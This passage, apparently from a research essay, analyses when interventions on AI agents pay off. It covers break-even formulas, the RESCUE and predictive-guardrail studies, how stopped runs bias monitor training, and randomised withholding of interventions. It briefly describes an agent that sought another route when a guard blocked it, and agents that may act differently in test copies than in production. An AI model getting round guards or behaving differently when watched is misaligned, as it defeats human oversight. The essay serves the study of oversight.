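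Let *p* be the failure rate without intervention, *r* the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and *d* the share of successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if *p* is above *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, run both with and without the intervention, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%. The failure rate therefore had to exceed 82%, and it was 89%.

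The maintenance agent is at the other end of the scale because it rarely causes harm. With *p* at 0.002 and *r* at 0.8, an intervention could spoil at most 0.16% of safe runs and still help overall, if a spoiled task is as bad as a deletion. If a deletion is as bad as 200 spoiled tasks, the limit rises to 32%. A gentle intervention, such as asking the server's owner before continuing, can therefore help overall even when most alarms are false.

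Undoing an action also gives the agent a second try, which may help whether or not the alarm was right. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the response to it fixes the failure, and comparing responses with the number of attempts held equal.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons for robot arms. The researchers saved the state of a simulator every few steps, then restored it and tried different responses, for a total of 128,340 continuations. They call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%. Of 66 failed runs by one robot model, only 14 contained a recoverable state if the robot carried on, but 33 did if the arm first froze, let go and pulled back. When the researchers made the robot's movements less accurate, the same manoeuvre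 reduced the number of failed runs with a recoverable state from 51 to 41 of 87. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the response as well as the state.

Their other test concerned stopping a run and starting again. This saves time on doomed runs and wastes a reset on good ones. The two effects balance at a false-alarm rate of

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{cost saved per caught failure}}{\text{extra cost per false alarm}}$$

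One monitor caught 88% of failures, and stopping a failing run early saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm used the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, including the new attempt. With 13.7% of runs failing, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. In 15 comparisons, no monitor was shown to use fewer resources than never intervening, although the monitors had come out ahead on the usual measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 cases. One monitor did save resources in some tests with less accurate robots, which failed more often.

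This result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so an early stop could save only time. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm always came soon enough to prevent that damage. The break-even rate for the same monitor would then be about 11%, and using it would be worthwhile. RESCUE is a good reason to do this calculation before switching on an automatic stop, but it doesn't show that stopping harmful runs loses more than it saves.

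### More use of predictions, no steady gain in safety

Some guardrails have a language model predict the consequences of each action and pass the prediction to the agent. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that worked without predictions, agents that could ask for one, and agents for which every relevant action was checked, then blocked if the prediction was bad. Four agent models did digital office work and simulated household tasks. The office scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the household figure is the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

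| Agent model | Office safety: none | Optional | Blocking | Office tasks done: none | Blocking | Household: none | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

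Optional predictions made little consistent difference. Blocking improved safety in the office tasks for all four models, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but it helped only one model in the household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

More troublingly, safety improved even without correct predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations given to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text, its office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so some of the gain from blocking may come from preventing work rather than from predicting harm. A fair test would include a guardrail that blocks the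 same number of actions at random.

Accurate checks of single actions weren't enough either. When Zhao and colleagues first ran each action in an isolated copy of the environment, the safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. In a separate test of seven prediction models on recorded runs, several missed many more risks beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy held up. All seven were general-purpose language models, so specially trained predictors such as DreamGuard, or JANUS, which learns to predict risks and judge them together, might do better.

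### What a stopped run hides

Interventions that work create a problem for the next round of training. Suppose the operator revokes every stray credential as soon as the agent finds it. The next 10,000 runs contain 200 credentials and no deletions, and nobody can tell which 20 runs would have ended badly. What the monitor learns depends on how the operator records the stopped runs:

| Treatment of the 200 stopped runs | Estimated risk at the credential | Estimated risk at the start |
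|---|---|---|
| Label them safe | 0 | 0 |
| Label them harmful | 1 | 0.02 |
| Leave them out | No estimate | 0 |
| Train their last step toward the old estimate | 0.1 | 0.002 |

Labelling them safe is the most dangerous choice, because the retrained monitor would stop raising the alarm and the deletions would return. With TD learning, the last option keeps the old estimate without checking it against new evidence.

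Selective stopping is harder to notice. If a skilled reviewer stops 16 of the 20 runs that are heading for a deletion and lets the rest continue, the log contains 4 deletions in 184 finished runs. The estimated risk falls to about 0.02, and a more skilled reviewer would make the agent appear even safer.

### Values for the agent and its guard together

Once a guard is in place, the risk values for the agent alone no longer predict what will happen. The prefix risk at the credential is 0.1 for the agent alone and 0 if the guard always revokes the credential in time. The operator needs the first number to decide whether the guard is worth having, and the second to forecast the number of deletions.

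Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, learn values for the combined system. A learning agent proposes moves in Atari games, and a guard with fixed rules replaces any forbidden move with the nearest permitted one. The guarded backup, their training target, counts only permitted actions at the next step. In its simplest form, with *A*<sub>safe</sub> for the set of those actions, it is

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\, E\big[\max_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a')\big]$$

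Guarded backups exclude moves that the guard blocks, so the agent doesn't value a state for moves it can never make. In six games, replacing them with ordinary backups lowered scores by 13% to 33%. These results measure game performance rather than harm, and the method needs an existing rule for which actions are safe.

For a monitor, the corresponding step is to remove the blocked actions from the agent's policy and scale up the probabilities of the others so they sum to 1. This assumes that a blocked agent chooses among its remaining actions in the same proportions as before. The agent in the Medicare incident instead looked for another way in. If the maintenance agent found a second route to the deletion in half of the runs where the guard blocked the first, the guarded risk at the credential would be 0.05, but the risk calculated from the scaled policy would be 0.

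### A new version of the agent

An updated agent follows a different policy, but the operator can try to reuse old logs by weighting each run by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights become extreme over long runs. If the new agent is 10% more likely to take each of 50 logged actions, the run counts about 117 times (1.1⁵⁰) as much as before. A few old runs then determine the estimate. Cai and colleagues instead start training mostly on old data and gradually raise the share of new data to one half, which is steadier but needs new runs.

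A score that developers use as a training signal, or that the agent knows about, may stop tracking harm.

### Withholding some interventions at random

An operator can learn directly what stopped runs would have done by letting some of them continue. If the operator withholds the intervention in a random 10% of alarms, 20 of the 200 runs with a credential continue. The choice has to be random, because a person would let the harmless-looking runs through. Each run that continues then represents ten runs that raised an alarm, and the difference in deletion rates between the two groups measures the intervention's effect. Vasudev and colleagues did something close to this in their pilot, on tasks where a failure hurt nobody.

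If the harm is real, withholding the intervention in the 20 runs would lead to about 2 deletions, costing 2,000 dollars, and the estimated risk would still have a typical error of 0.07. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take 225 such runs and lead to about 22 deletions.

Randomly withholding an intervention raises ethical problems that are harder to resolve than its financial cost. It is acceptable only where the worst outcome is small and reversible, and where those who would bear it have agreed. An operator may risk its own staging data after making a fresh backup, but it has no right to risk other people's records without their consent. The stronger its reasons for thinking the intervention works, the harder it is to justify withholding it. For example, it would have been indefensible to let a flagged agent explore the Medicare server for another hour to improve a risk estimate.

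For more serious harms, the operator can restart flagged runs in an isolated copy with invented data, as Zhang et al. and Ahmedt-Aristizabal et al. did in their simulators. Both substitutes rely on the agent treating staging servers and isolated copies as it treats production. If the agent is more or less careful with production data, the estimate would be wrong for production, where the operator can't check it.
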